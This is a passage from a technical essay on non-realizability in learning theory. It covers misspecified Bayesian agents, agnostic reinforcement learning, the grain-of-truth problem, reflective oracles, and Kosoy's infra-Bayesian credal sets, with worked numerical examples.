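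Gelb calls the agent's forecast on strict alternation a reasonable approximation and says its forecast on the growing runs never becomes a good one. That is right for the forecasts, but the order reverses if the agent scores a point for each toss it guesses correctly. On the growing runs, it guesses wrong for roughly the first third of each long run and right for the rest, so it wins about two rounds in three. On strict alternation it wins none because, like the agent in the opening section, it guesses whichever face has come up more often. Guessing heads every time, the best policy under many of the agent's own hypotheses, would have won half the rounds.

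### The nearest hypothesis

Laplace's rule settles at 1/2 on the alternating coin because the fair coin is the nearest hypothesis to the data. The relevant distance is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution μ over outcomes *y* and a hypothesis ν, it is

$$D(\mu\,\|\,\nu)=\sum_y \mu(y)\,\ln\frac{\mu(y)}{\nu(y)}.$$

Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that the posterior eventually concentrates on the hypotheses that minimize this distance. In the standard setting, observations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The version used in Jin's *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) also requires the truth and the hypotheses to agree on which outcomes are possible. Jin's hypotheses form a closed, bounded set, and the prior is smooth and positive everywhere on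 it.

The reason is the law of large numbers. On average, each observation changes the log odds between two hypotheses by the difference between their distances from the truth. Suppose the coin is fair and the agent's hypotheses are 0.7 and 0.4. Their distances are about 0.087 and 0.020, so the log odds move toward 0.4 by an average of 0.067 per toss. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds are about 800 to one in favor of 0.4.

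Berk showed that when several hypotheses are equally near the truth, the posterior need not converge within the set of nearest ones. The endless oscillation between 0.7 and 0.3 on a fair coin is an example, since both hypotheses are at distance 0.087. The theorem does not cover the growing runs, because their long-run frequency never settles and so there is no fixed nearest hypothesis.

Hypotheses that fit the data equally well can also differ in ways that matter for decisions. Jin considers a worker who attributes a stalled career to a combination of ability and circumstances. Zero ability fits the data whatever the circumstances, while positive ability fits equally well only if circumstances cancel it exactly. Only the second explanation gives the worker a reason to change employers. Jin proves that with a continuum of hypotheses the posterior favors explanations that need fewer exact coincidences,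 so the worker comes to blame ability.

### How the nearest hypothesis can give bad advice

Relative entropy measures how well a hypothesis predicts, without accounting for rewards. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) point out in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that a smaller relative entropy means a better average score under logarithmic loss, which is −ln *p* when an outcome that was given probability *p* occurs. However, an agent may need to be accurate about something other than what this score measures.

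Suppose an agent can take or refuse a gamble each round and sees the outcome either way. The gamble gains 1 point 99 percent of the time and loses 200 points 1 percent of the time, so taking it loses about 1 point a round on average. The agent considers two hypotheses, one that puts the chance of a loss at 0.1 percent and one that puts it at 5 percent. Their distances from the truth are about 0.014 and 0.025, so the first is nearer. After 1,000 rounds with ten losses, the posterior odds in its favor are about 43,000 to one. Under that hypothesis the gamble gains an average of 0.8 points a round, so the agent keeps taking it forever, although it would refuse under the other hypothesis.

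The problem is worse when the agent's actions determine what it sees, because the hypothesis nearest the truth then depends on the action. Suppose a commuter earns 1 point for a clear road and nothing for a jam, and can choose between two roads, each clear on half of all days, and a train known to be worth 0.6 points. The commuter is sure that one road is clear 90 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, but doesn't know which is which. After a few weeks on the north road, what the commuter has seen fits 40 percent much better than 90, so the commuter concludes that the south road is the good one and switches. The same thing then happens on the south road. Whatever odds the commuter gives the two hypotheses, at least one road has an expected value of 0.65 points or more, so the commuter never takes the train and earns on average 0.1 points a day less than it would give.

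Jin credits Yaw Nyarko with showing in 1991 that a misspecified agent can cycle forever in this way. A way of acting is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is a best response to some belief over the hypotheses closest to the data it generates. Taking either road fails this condition, as does taking the train. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) cites a proof that every model has at least one such equilibrium if agents may randomize. In this example, the equilibrium is to choose a road by tossing a fair coin, which leaves the commuter just as badly off as cycling forever. Jin adds that cycles can occur even when the truth is in the hypothesis class, though only for truths to which a smooth prior assigns probability zero.

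### Competing with the best hypothesis in the class

Agnostic learning drops the assumption that the hypothesis class contains the truth. The learner only has to do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the class, whatever the data.

Bayesian forecasters already do this under logarithmic loss. The inequality ξ(*x*) ≥ *w*(ν)ν(*x*) holds for every hypothesis ν in the class, true or not, so

$$-\ln \xi(x)\;\le\;-\ln\nu(x)+\ln\frac{1}{w(\nu)}.$$

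If an agent gives each of two coin models a prior weight of one half, its total log loss on any sequence, however long, is at most ln 2 more than the better model's.

For right-or-wrong guesses there is no such guarantee, as the alternating coin showed. Leike gives a construction by Shane Legg that defeats any deterministic guesser by making each toss land on the face the guesser thinks less likely. The guesser is always wrong, while one of the two constant guesses is right at least half the time. The standard remedy is to randomize, giving each of *N* experts a weight that shrinks exponentially with the expert's mistakes and following an expert drawn at random according to the weights in each round. If the sequence is fixed in advance, the expected number of mistakes over *n* rounds exceeds the best expert's by at most √(*n* ln *N* / 2). For two constant guesses and 10,000 rounds, this bound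 is about 59 extra mistakes.

The theory for classification is just as complete. A class of yes-or-no classifiers is agnostically learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that members of the class can label in every possible way.

These methods need to score every hypothesis on the same data. A forecaster who guessed heads and saw tails knows how a guess of tails would have done, but an agent that turned left does not know what it would have found on the right, and its next observation also depends on having turned left. If an episode has 30 steps with two actions each, an agent acting at random follows any given plan to the end about once in a billion episodes.

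### Agnostic reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of learning theory that studies such agents. The agnostic version usually starts from a class Π of policies, and the goal is to find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best in Π. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that starting from a class of policies requires less than starting from a class of models. Taking the best policy for each model turns any class of models into an equally large class of policies, but there is no general way to recover a class of models from a class of policies.

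Jia and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, show how expensive the problem can be. With *A* actions, *S* states and episodes of *H* steps, some policy classes require a number of samples of the order of

$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\;|\Pi|,\;SA\}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This holds even if the learner can reset the environment to any state and try any action there. In classification, the corresponding number grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class. For a class of a million, that means a factor of about 14 instead of a million.

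Learners therefore need some structure to exploit, but several natural kinds are insufficient or require very many samples. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank MDPs and Rich Observations* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the environment's transitions have a low rank *d*, meaning roughly that a few hidden factors govern them. The number of samples its algorithm needs grows only logarithmically with |Π| but exponentially with *d*, and the paper proves that the exponential growth is unavoidable without further assumptions. Jia and colleagues also find a policy class that is simple by a measure they call spanning capacity but still requires more than polynomially many samples if the agent must play every episode from the start. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2025) shows that even with free resets and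 a strong assumption about the policy class, the number of samples needed cannot be made to depend only on how hard the environment is to explore.

On the positive side, Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, prove sample bounds for three algorithms that improve a policy by small steps. They assume that the policy class is convex and that any policy in it that can't be improved by a small step within the class is close to the best in the class. The second assumption is weaker than the usual ones, but it still concerns how the class fits the environment.

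*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states the goal in terms of environments. For a hypothesis class *H*, a true environment μ and some measure of distance *d*, Kosoy wants bounds of the form

$$\mathrm{Regret}_n\;\le\;o(n)+n\cdot\inf_{\nu\in H}d(\nu,\mu).$$

The first term is the reward lost while learning, which becomes negligible per step. The second is a permanent loss proportional to the distance between the truth and the nearest hypothesis. If that distance is 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent may lose one percent of the maximum reward forever. Kosoy cites a result of this form by Andrea Zanette and colleagues for hypotheses about the value of actions, and lists bounds for hypotheses about the environment itself as a direction for further research.

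If *d* compares probabilities of whole histories, small errors at each step accumulate until almost any wrong hypothesis has the maximum distance of 1 from the truth, and the bound then allows the agent to lose as much as possible. A useful distance has to measure error per step, and the class has to contain a hypothesis close to the truth by that measure. This demands a lot of an agent that is part of the world it is modeling and so cannot describe that world exactly.

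Kosoy also observes that Bayes-optimality does not seem to imply a bound of this kind. With the alternating coin, for example, every fixed bias is at a distance of 1/2 from the truth, measured by the average error in the probability of each toss. The bound would therefore allow the agent to lose about half the rounds, but the Bayesian agent loses all of them. Kosoy proposes replacing each hypothesis with a generalized credal set, which also takes account of environments near the original one and penalizes them for their distance from it.

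## Why an agent's prior cannot contain itself, its world or its successor

A short argument about the cost of computation leads to the conclusion that an agent cannot have the exact truth about a world that contains it in its prior. The same argument covers the agent's model of itself and its model of a more powerful successor:

1. An agent has to work with every hypothesis in its prior, both to update on what it observes and to plan.
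2. Each hypothesis must therefore take less computation than the agent as a whole.
3. A world that contains the agent takes at least as much computation as the agent does, and so does a successor that thinks harder than the agent.
4. So the exact truth about such a world or such a successor is not in the prior.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that "the agent just is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". Kosoy called self-modeling a special case of non-realizability and said that thinking about self-improving agents leads to the same problem.

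Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses "irreflexivity" to mean an agent's inability to specify a hypothesis with greater computational complexity than its own. This definition doesn't cover an exact copy of the agent, which is no more complex than the agent. The first two premises still rule out such a copy as a hypothesis, because an agent that runs a hypothesis and does anything else uses more computation than the hypothesis.

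An agent that modifies itself needs a model of itself, and Gelb argues that the setting is non-realizable because that model can't be perfect. This argument applies to successors that compute at least as much as their predecessors, which are the ones that make Vingean reflection difficult. Gelb applies it to any setting with self-modification, which is too broad, because a chess program that could replace itself with one that resigns on the first move could easily predict its successor.

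Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can obtain its own complete source code and use it in a calculation. But the program cannot run that code to the end before it acts, because the copy would first have to run its own copy to the end, and so on forever. Demski and Garrabrant present the problem as a lack of storage, but an agent's model of itself is limited by this regress instead.

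### How large the gap is

The second premise puts an agent far outside its own hypothesis class. By the opening section's calculation, from the forum exchange under *World-models containing self-models*, an agent that runs every hypothesis of up to *l* bits needs about 2^*l* times the computing time it allows each hypothesis.

Daniel Dewey wrote the post under the username danieldewey. The commenter who made the calculation, whom he calls Jessica, is almost certainly Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher. Dewey had argued that self-modeling is hard for uncomputable agents such as AIXI but not for ordinary programs, which can learn about themselves along with everything else.

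Dewey's example is a system that learns how each action changes its environment and plans by searching through sequences of actions. One action gives a fairly large reward but forces the system to do nothing for the rest of the episode. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, an ordinary action earns 1 point and the special action earns 3. The system plans as if it could take the special action ten times and earn 30 points. It therefore takes that action immediately and finishes with 3 points, when it could have earned 12 by saving it for the last step. More experience does not help, because the system learns the effects of each action but never learns that it will not be free to choose its later actions.

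Dewey proposed adding a second model that predicts the next state from the current state alone. That model implicitly includes the agent's own behavior, so the agent can learn that the special action leads to a bad outcome. Taylor replied that such a model does not reason about the agent's source code. If some property of the code affects a later outcome, the agent cannot learn this until it runs that part of the code. The remedy is especially limited for successors, because a successor that has never run has no behavior to learn from.

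Dewey still thought that, given enough evidence, a limited system should be able to reach any computable hypothesis, including a model of itself, and that such hypotheses should be "in its class". Taylor offered the calculation in reply. Dewey then accepted that the problems were real and traced them to logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection, which "seem like two sides of the same coin". Taylor agreed, though neither used the term non-realizability.

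The factor of 2^*l* depends on the agent running its hypotheses one at a time, which many learners do not do. Laplace's rule, for example, covers infinitely many biases with two counts. Such shortcuts rely on the hypotheses sharing a simple form, which arbitrary programs do not. Still, the calculation describes only one design, so it does not prove that every agent faces a gap of that size.

### An environment that does the opposite

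In the interview, Kosoy also gave a reason that does not involve counting. Nobody can reliably tell an agent what it will do, because the agent may hear the prediction and do the opposite. If the environment does the opposite of what the agent forecasts, the same reasoning gives a proof that holds however the agent organizes its computation.

Suppose an agent forecasts a sequence of bits with a program that computes each probability as an exact fraction. Let ξ be its forecast. As in Legg's construction against deterministic guessers, the environment runs a copy of the program and outputs whichever bit the forecast makes less likely, or 0 if the two are tied. Every bit that occurs then had a forecast probability of at most 1/2, so after *n* bits

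$$\xi(x_1\dots x_n)\;\le\;2^{-n}.$$

If the prior gave this environment a weight *w*, the agent's probability for the sequence could never fall below *w*, because the environment produces that sequence with certainty. For a weight of one in a million, the two conditions contradict each other at the twentieth bit. A smaller positive weight only delays the contradiction, so the weight must be zero.

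The environment only has to run the agent's forecasting program and make one extra comparison per bit. Any forecaster that a computer can run in this way therefore leaves out environments barely more complex than itself. A richer prior does not help, because the environment can copy the new forecaster too.

The proof rules out only an environment that contradicts the agent's forecasts. An opponent in a competitive game has good reason to do this, but nobody would build a successor to contradict its predecessor. For most successors, the case for non-realizability has to rest on the amount of computation required.

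### Agents that simulate each other

Two agents can prevent each other from making predictions, even if neither intends to. Suppose Alice decides what to do by running Bob's program to the end and choosing the best reply, while Bob does the same with Alice's program. If both programs finished, Alice's would take longer than Bob's, because it runs all of Bob's and then does further work. Bob's would take longer than Alice's for the same reason, which is a contradiction, so neither program finishes and neither agent ever acts.

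*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a scene in William Goldman's *The Princess Bride*. Vizzini has to guess which of two cups Westley has poisoned, and gets lost reasoning about what Westley will think Vizzini thinks.

One agent can still predict another if the second doesn't try to predict the first. Gelb imagines a powerful predictor, Omega, with a perfect model of Bob. If Bob had a perfect model of Omega, it would include Omega's model of Bob, so Bob would have a perfect model of himself. In Newcomb's problem, Omega fills a box with money only if it has predicted that the player will leave a second box behind. Kosoy concludes that a player whom Omega can predict cannot predict Omega, so the true environment is outside the player's hypothesis class.

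A successor may have the same advantage over its predecessor, because it can study the predecessor's code and records with more computing power than the predecessor had. The predecessor has to make its decision about the successor before then.

### Truths that are easy to learn and hard to use

A commenter on Gelb's post doubts that a learner needs to simulate a hypothesis to learn whether it is true. The example given uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to each other, and an independent set is a set of points with no lines between them. No known method quickly finds the size of the largest clique or the largest independent set in all large graphs.

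Suppose graphs are labelled with whole numbers, and a learner has just two hypotheses: each label is the size of the graph's largest clique, or it is the size of its largest independent set. The learner cannot compute either hypothesis on large graphs. But it can choose which graphs to ask about, so it asks for the label of a graph on *n* points in which every pair is connected. The largest clique there has *n* points and the largest independent set has one, so a single answer shows which hypothesis is correct. The commenter concludes that the difficulty of learning should depend on the complexity of the whole class of hypotheses, not of its individual members.

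A commenter under the post accepts the example but considers it mostly immaterial because, outside contrived cases, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. A prior for the real world would have to be specifiable by people who don't already know everything, feasible to learn, and broad enough to include an exact description of the universe. The commenter finds it extremely implausible that any class meets all three conditions.

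That is a judgment about which classes exist, not a proof, and the example does refute the first premise as a general rule. But a learner that identifies the right hypothesis may be unable to use it. If the learner earned a point for each correct label on large, difficult graphs, it would know exactly which rule produced the labels and still get many of them wrong. Its regret would keep growing even though the problem is realizable. Similarly, a predecessor with its successor's source code can identify the right program but cannot run it.

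In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy makes the more cautious claim that the hypotheses a limited agent can use are usually feasible to simulate. Exceptions are easy to construct. Suppose a screen shows the results of a calculation that would take the agent a century, and a lever beside it always gives one point. The agent cannot predict the screen, but it can follow the best policy by pulling the lever.

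The third premise also needs a condition, because in learning theory a hypothesis only has to predict what the agent observes. A supercomputer in a sealed room might see only a lamp that never goes out. Its world is at least as complex as the supercomputer itself, but a very short program predicts its observations perfectly. The world's complexity makes the problem non-realizable only when it affects the agent's observations. It is likely to do so when the world contains rival agents, or a successor whose decisions determine the reward.

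### The grain-of-truth problem in games

Game theorists encountered this obstacle while studying how rational players learn. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who play the same game repeatedly and see each other's moves. They proved that if each player's prior gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use, the players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

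The grain-of-truth problem is whether all players can have such priors at once. Solving it requires a class of strategies such that a Bayesian who considers every strategy in the class possible has a best strategy that is also in the class. Otherwise, rational players will choose strategies outside each other's priors.

Small classes with this property are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. In one such class, each strategy cooperates until either a fixed round *t* arrives or the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The class also includes the strategy with no fixed round, which defects only after the opponent does. A Bayesian who expects the opponent to start defecting in round 50 may do best to start in round 49, and the strategy that does so is also in the class. But a Bayesian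 whose prior covers only this class assigns zero probability to an opponent forgiving a defection.

The property fails for the class of all computable strategies, because a best reply to a mixture of them need not be computable. Giving the players an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, does not solve the problem if the oracle's answers are fixed. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that for any such oracle, the best predictor for the corresponding Solomonoff class needs more power than the oracle provides. A stronger oracle makes that predictor computable, but it also enlarges the class, and the best predictor for the larger class is not computable even with the stronger oracle.

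John Nachbar, and separately Dean Foster and Peyton Young, proved that no suitable class exists under various conditions. According to Wyeth and colleagues, it took 22 years for anyone to find a class of any breadth.

### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the infinite regress with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. Programs can query it about themselves or about other programs that use the same oracle. Each query is about whether a given program, on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than some fraction *p*. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*. If a program sometimes runs forever, the oracle divides the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1.

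A program can query an oracle about whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *r*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*.

- If 1 − *r* were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then *r* would be 1 and the program would never output 1.
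- If 1 − *r* were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then *r* would be 0 and the program would always output 1.
- If 1 − *r* is exactly 1/2, the oracle is free to answer at random with *r* = 1/2, and everything is consistent.

The program is therefore an ordinary coin toss, and the oracle describes it correctly. The proof about the contrary environment no longer works, because it needs an environment that can always determine which bit has the lower forecast probability.

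The infinite regress disappears as well. To predict Bob, Alice asks whether the probability that he makes a given move is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to within a thousandth. She never runs Bob's program, so it doesn't matter that Bob asks the same kind of question about her.

Alice can also use the oracle to choose between two actions, *a* and *b*. She writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

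$$\tfrac12\bigl[\,V(a)-V(b)+1\,\bigr],$$

where *V* is the expected value of each action on a scale from 0 to 1, and asks whether this probability exceeds 1/2. The answer is yes if *a* is better and no if *b* is better. If they are equally good, the oracle may choose at random, which costs Alice nothing.

The random choice matters in matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Any predictable player loses to an opponent who has learned the pattern, so the only equilibrium of a single round is for both to choose each side with equal probability. Bayesian players have no reason to randomize, since some deterministic strategy is always at least as good according to their beliefs. With a reflective oracle, the randomness comes from exact ties.

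Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein applied reflective oracles to learning agents in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their class consists of everything that a program with access to one reflective oracle can compute. It includes a Bayesian mixture over the class and the best strategies for an agent that uses this mixture as its prior. Unlike AIXI, such an agent can have the true environment in its hypothesis class even when that environment contains another agent of the same kind.

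No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle. But for at least one such oracle, a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answers, though nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls the solution "purely theoretical" but suggests that it could lead to practical approximations.

### What the 2025 papers add

Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the three inventors of the 2016 solution, report that the 2016 work did not fully state or prove an answer to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. That work concentrated on players who don't know the game and use Thompson sampling. The new paper covers ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game. It proves that these players come close to a Nash equilibrium without needing to know that their opponents are Bayesians.

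The paper also explains why the impossibility theorems don't apply to its class. Nachbar's theorems assume, among other things, that for every randomized strategy the class contains a deterministic one that only takes actions the randomized strategy would take with more than some minimum probability. The reflective class doesn't satisfy this assumption, because it contains a strategy that at each step *t* consults the oracle about program number *t* in a list of all programs and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy is on that list, so at some step it takes an action that the contrary strategy would never take.

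Foster and Young's theorem applies to games with a small random amount added to each payoff. Exact ties then have probability zero, so rational players of matching pennies do not randomize and cannot learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs are impossible in their setting. They add that the oracle influences the players' beliefs through programs that never halt, and that this is enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. Their reply resolves the contradiction, but the solution is delicate because learning in matching pennies depends on an oracle that fits the players' beliefs together exactly.

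The same paper applies reflective oracles to Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own future actions. Self-AIXI predicts those actions, as it would predict anything else, instead of planning them. It then takes the action that leads to the best result given its predictions. Earlier work on Self-AIXI assumed that the class of policies the agent considers includes its own policy, but did not construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues construct one, so an agent can have a grain of truth about its future self.

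Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, drop the division between agent and environment. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, and predicts the agent's actions as well as its observations. The predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is in the class, so they treat this condition, the grain of truth, as the central difficulty. They again use reflective oracles to obtain a class that contains the agent and every computable universe.

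Under such a prior, an agent's action can be evidence about what others will do. Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that is 90 percent sure its copy will do whatever it does expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.3 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that treats its choice as unrelated to the other's always expects more from defecting. Leike's earlier convergence result did not guarantee cooperation even in the repeated game, because permanent defection is also a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to a different kind of equilibrium, in which each agent responds best to its beliefs about how its actions and the others' are related.

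Kusum shows that the best predictor can learn rules that cover only part of the data, because it belongs to its own hypothesis class. Suppose every second bit repeats the one before it, while the remaining bits follow no computable pattern. No computable hypothesis describes the whole sequence, but one hypothesis in the class can predict the repeats with certainty and copy the predictor's own forecasts for all the other bits. If that hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe, including a fixed overhead, the predictor's total logarithmic loss on the repeated bits is at most 100 ln 2. It therefore assigns the correct repeat a probability below one half fewer than 100 times in the whole infinite sequence. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule, though a normalized version succeeds.

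### One oracle for all agents

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy objects that many different reflective oracles exist and the solution works only if all agents use the same one. In effect, someone has to coordinate the design of all the agents.

Two drivers who approach each other on a narrow road illustrate the problem. Each wants to keep left if the other is more likely to keep left, and right otherwise. One reflective oracle can predict that both will keep left, and another that both will keep right. Each prediction is consistent, because drivers who follow it make it true. If the drivers consult different oracles, one keeps left, the other keeps right, and they collide. Each driver's strategy can also be outside the class that the other's oracle defines, in which case neither driver's prior contains a grain of truth about the other.

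Wyeth and colleagues concede that assuming a shared oracle is hard to justify for players in general. They find the assumption more reasonable when an agent predicts itself, and speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It is also easier to justify for a predecessor and its successor, because the predecessor designs the successor and can give it the same oracle.

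But the oracle puts the successor in the predecessor's prior by removing the difference in computing power between them. As Taylor points out in the exchange under *World-models containing self-models*, an agent with a reflective oracle can see a smarter agent's probabilities for every action. If Deep Blue's programmers had such an oracle, they could read off the program's moves and play as well as it did, so Vinge's principle would not limit them. An agent with limited computing power has no obvious equivalent of the oracle. Taylor writes that a theory for such agents still needs "a story for why a weak agent can reason about a smart agent".

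## Imprecise and infra-Bayesian hypotheses

Reflective oracles allow an agent's prior to include the exact truth, but no ordinary program can imitate such an oracle. Kosoy's approach leaves the exact truth outside the prior and makes each hypothesis a set of probability distributions. A hypothesis is correct if its set contains the true distribution. An agent can describe such a set without being able to describe the true distribution itself.

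### Credal sets and the worst case

Kosoy uses credal sets, which are closed (they include their boundaries) and convex (they include every mixture of their members). Suppose an urn contains a very large number of balls, all red or black, and an agent knows only that between 30 and 45 percent are red. The agent's credal set for the color of the next ball contains every distribution that gives red a probability from 0.3 to 0.45. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of this set, so it doesn't consider 0.3 more or less likely than 0.45. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risk with known odds.

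To value a bet *f*, the agent uses its lower expectation, the smallest expected value that any member of the credal set *C* gives it:

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_C[f]=\min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[f].$$

A bet that pays 1 point on red has a lower expectation of 0.3, and one that pays 1 point on black has a lower expectation of 0.55. The two values would sum to 1 under a single distribution. Here they fall short by 0.15, the width of the interval.

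When the agent has to act, the credal set describes environments, and the agent follows the maxmin rule, which selects the policy with the highest lower expectation:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu\in C}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[r_1+\dots+r_n].$$

Convexity doesn't affect this choice. The expected value under a mixture is an average of the expected values under its parts, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them.

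Both the sets and the rule predate their use in learning theory. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) traces the sets to work by Isaac Levi in 1980 and Peter Walley in 1991. Walley built a general theory of lower expectations, which he called "lower previsions". In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the maxmin rule a foundation by proving that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximizing the lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors.

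Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms differ from the standard ones mainly over hedging. In the standard theory, a mixture of two equally good bets is as good as either of them, but Gilboa and Schmeidler allow it to be better. Suppose the urn could contain any proportion of red balls. A bet on red has a lower expectation of 0, and so does a bet on black. But someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which color to bet on wins half the time whatever is in the urn, so this mixed bet has a lower expectation of 0.5.

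In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says that decision theorists and economists had been the main users of imprecise probability, the general name for this approach. Kosoy's contribution was to apply it to agents that learn.

### A sequence that is only half predictable

Kosoy began with forecasting. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) defines an incomplete model as a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. Kosoy's simplest example, from the 2021 AXRP interview, is a sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero and the rest follow no computable rule.

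The matching credal set contains every distribution that makes all the even-numbered bits zero with probability 1. Some of its members make the odd bits fair coin tosses. Others make them all ones, or make them match an uncomputable sequence exactly, such as a list of which programs eventually halt. Every member assigns probability 1 to bit 20 being zero, but the probability that the first ten odd bits are all ones ranges from 0 to 1 across the set, so the hypothesis does not constrain it.

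A Bayesian can't get the same effect by averaging over the members of the set, because the average is a single distribution that gives every event a definite probability. If the average makes each odd bit a fair coin toss, ten odd bits in a row will all be ones with probability 1/1,024. The average also makes it certain that half of the odd bits will be ones in the long run, which may be false.

Other averages have the same problem. If the agent can compute its forecasts, the contrary environment from the previous section can set the odd bits, so the agent's distribution has no grain of truth. In Kosoy's words, "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity." The credal set still contains the truth, because it allows any odd bits as long as the even bits are zero.

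Kosoy proved in 2017 that, for any countable family of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability one, to every model in the family that contains the true distribution. This holds even if an adversary chooses the true distribution and reacts to the forecasts. Kosoy describes this setting as partly realizable, because the true distribution has to fit some model in the family but no model has to describe it fully.

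The convergence is weaker than in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which covers every event in the infinite future. Kosoy uses the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which can give less weight to disagreements about the distant future. But Kosoy's forecaster can become reliable about a rule any fixed number of steps ahead, while agnostic methods usually give guarantees only for short-term forecasts.

The proof treats forecasts as prices in a betting market. Each incomplete model has gamblers whose bets make money if the model is true and the prices are inconsistent with it. The forecaster sets prices at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. No single gambler can therefore make an unlimited profit. Suppose the even bits are always zero, but a ticket that pays 1 point if the next even bit is zero stays priced at 0.9. A gambler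 who buys every ticket would gain 0.1 points each time, without limit, so the price must approach 1. Kosoy adapted this method from logical inductors, which use it to price mathematical statements.

Incomplete models can also involve chance. Suppose a sensor has three possible readings, and 30 percent of the time it shows one of them uniformly at random instead of the true state. Every reading has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is pointed at. The set of distributions that meet this bound is an incomplete model of anything seen through the sensor.

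### A prior over credal sets

An agent can give weights to credal sets just as a Bayesian gives weights to distributions. If the weight on the set *C*ᵢ is *w*ᵢ, the value of a bet is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\min_{P\in C_i}\mathbb{E}_P[f].$$

The agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages across hypotheses. It gets the same answer if it first averages the sets into one and then takes the worst case. For example, suppose the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses about the urn, one putting the probability of red between 0.3 and 0.45 and the other between 0.6 and 0.9. For a bet that pays 1 on red, the worst cases are 0.3 and 0.6, which average to 0.45. Averaging the endpoints first gives an interval from 0.45 to 0.675, whose worst case is also 0.45.

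To see how the weights change, suppose an agent earns a point for each even-numbered bit it guesses correctly. It gives equal weight to two credal sets, Zeros and Coins. Under Zeros, every even-numbered bit is zero. Under Coins, each is a fair coin toss. Both sets leave the odd-numbered bits open, but those bits don't affect the reward. Each set therefore gives exact probabilities for everything that matters to the agent, and the weights update by Bayes' rule. Each zero at an even position doubles the odds on Zeros, so after ten of them the odds are 1,024 to one, and the agent has learned the rule without assigning probabilities to the odd-numbered bits.

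### What Solomonoff induction can already learn

A Bayesian can object that learning to predict half of a sequence doesn't require credal sets. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that a version of Solomonoff induction can also do this. They were interested in tasks such as reading handwriting, where a fairly simple rule maps an image to the right letter but there may be no computable rule for which images appear.

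Their theorem covers any computable rule that predicts only some of the bits and is always right about those. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions, the predictor's probability for the correct bit at those positions converges to one, however irregular the remaining bits are. In the half-predictable sequence, the predictor still gives definite and possibly poor forecasts for the odd bits, but it learns the even ones.

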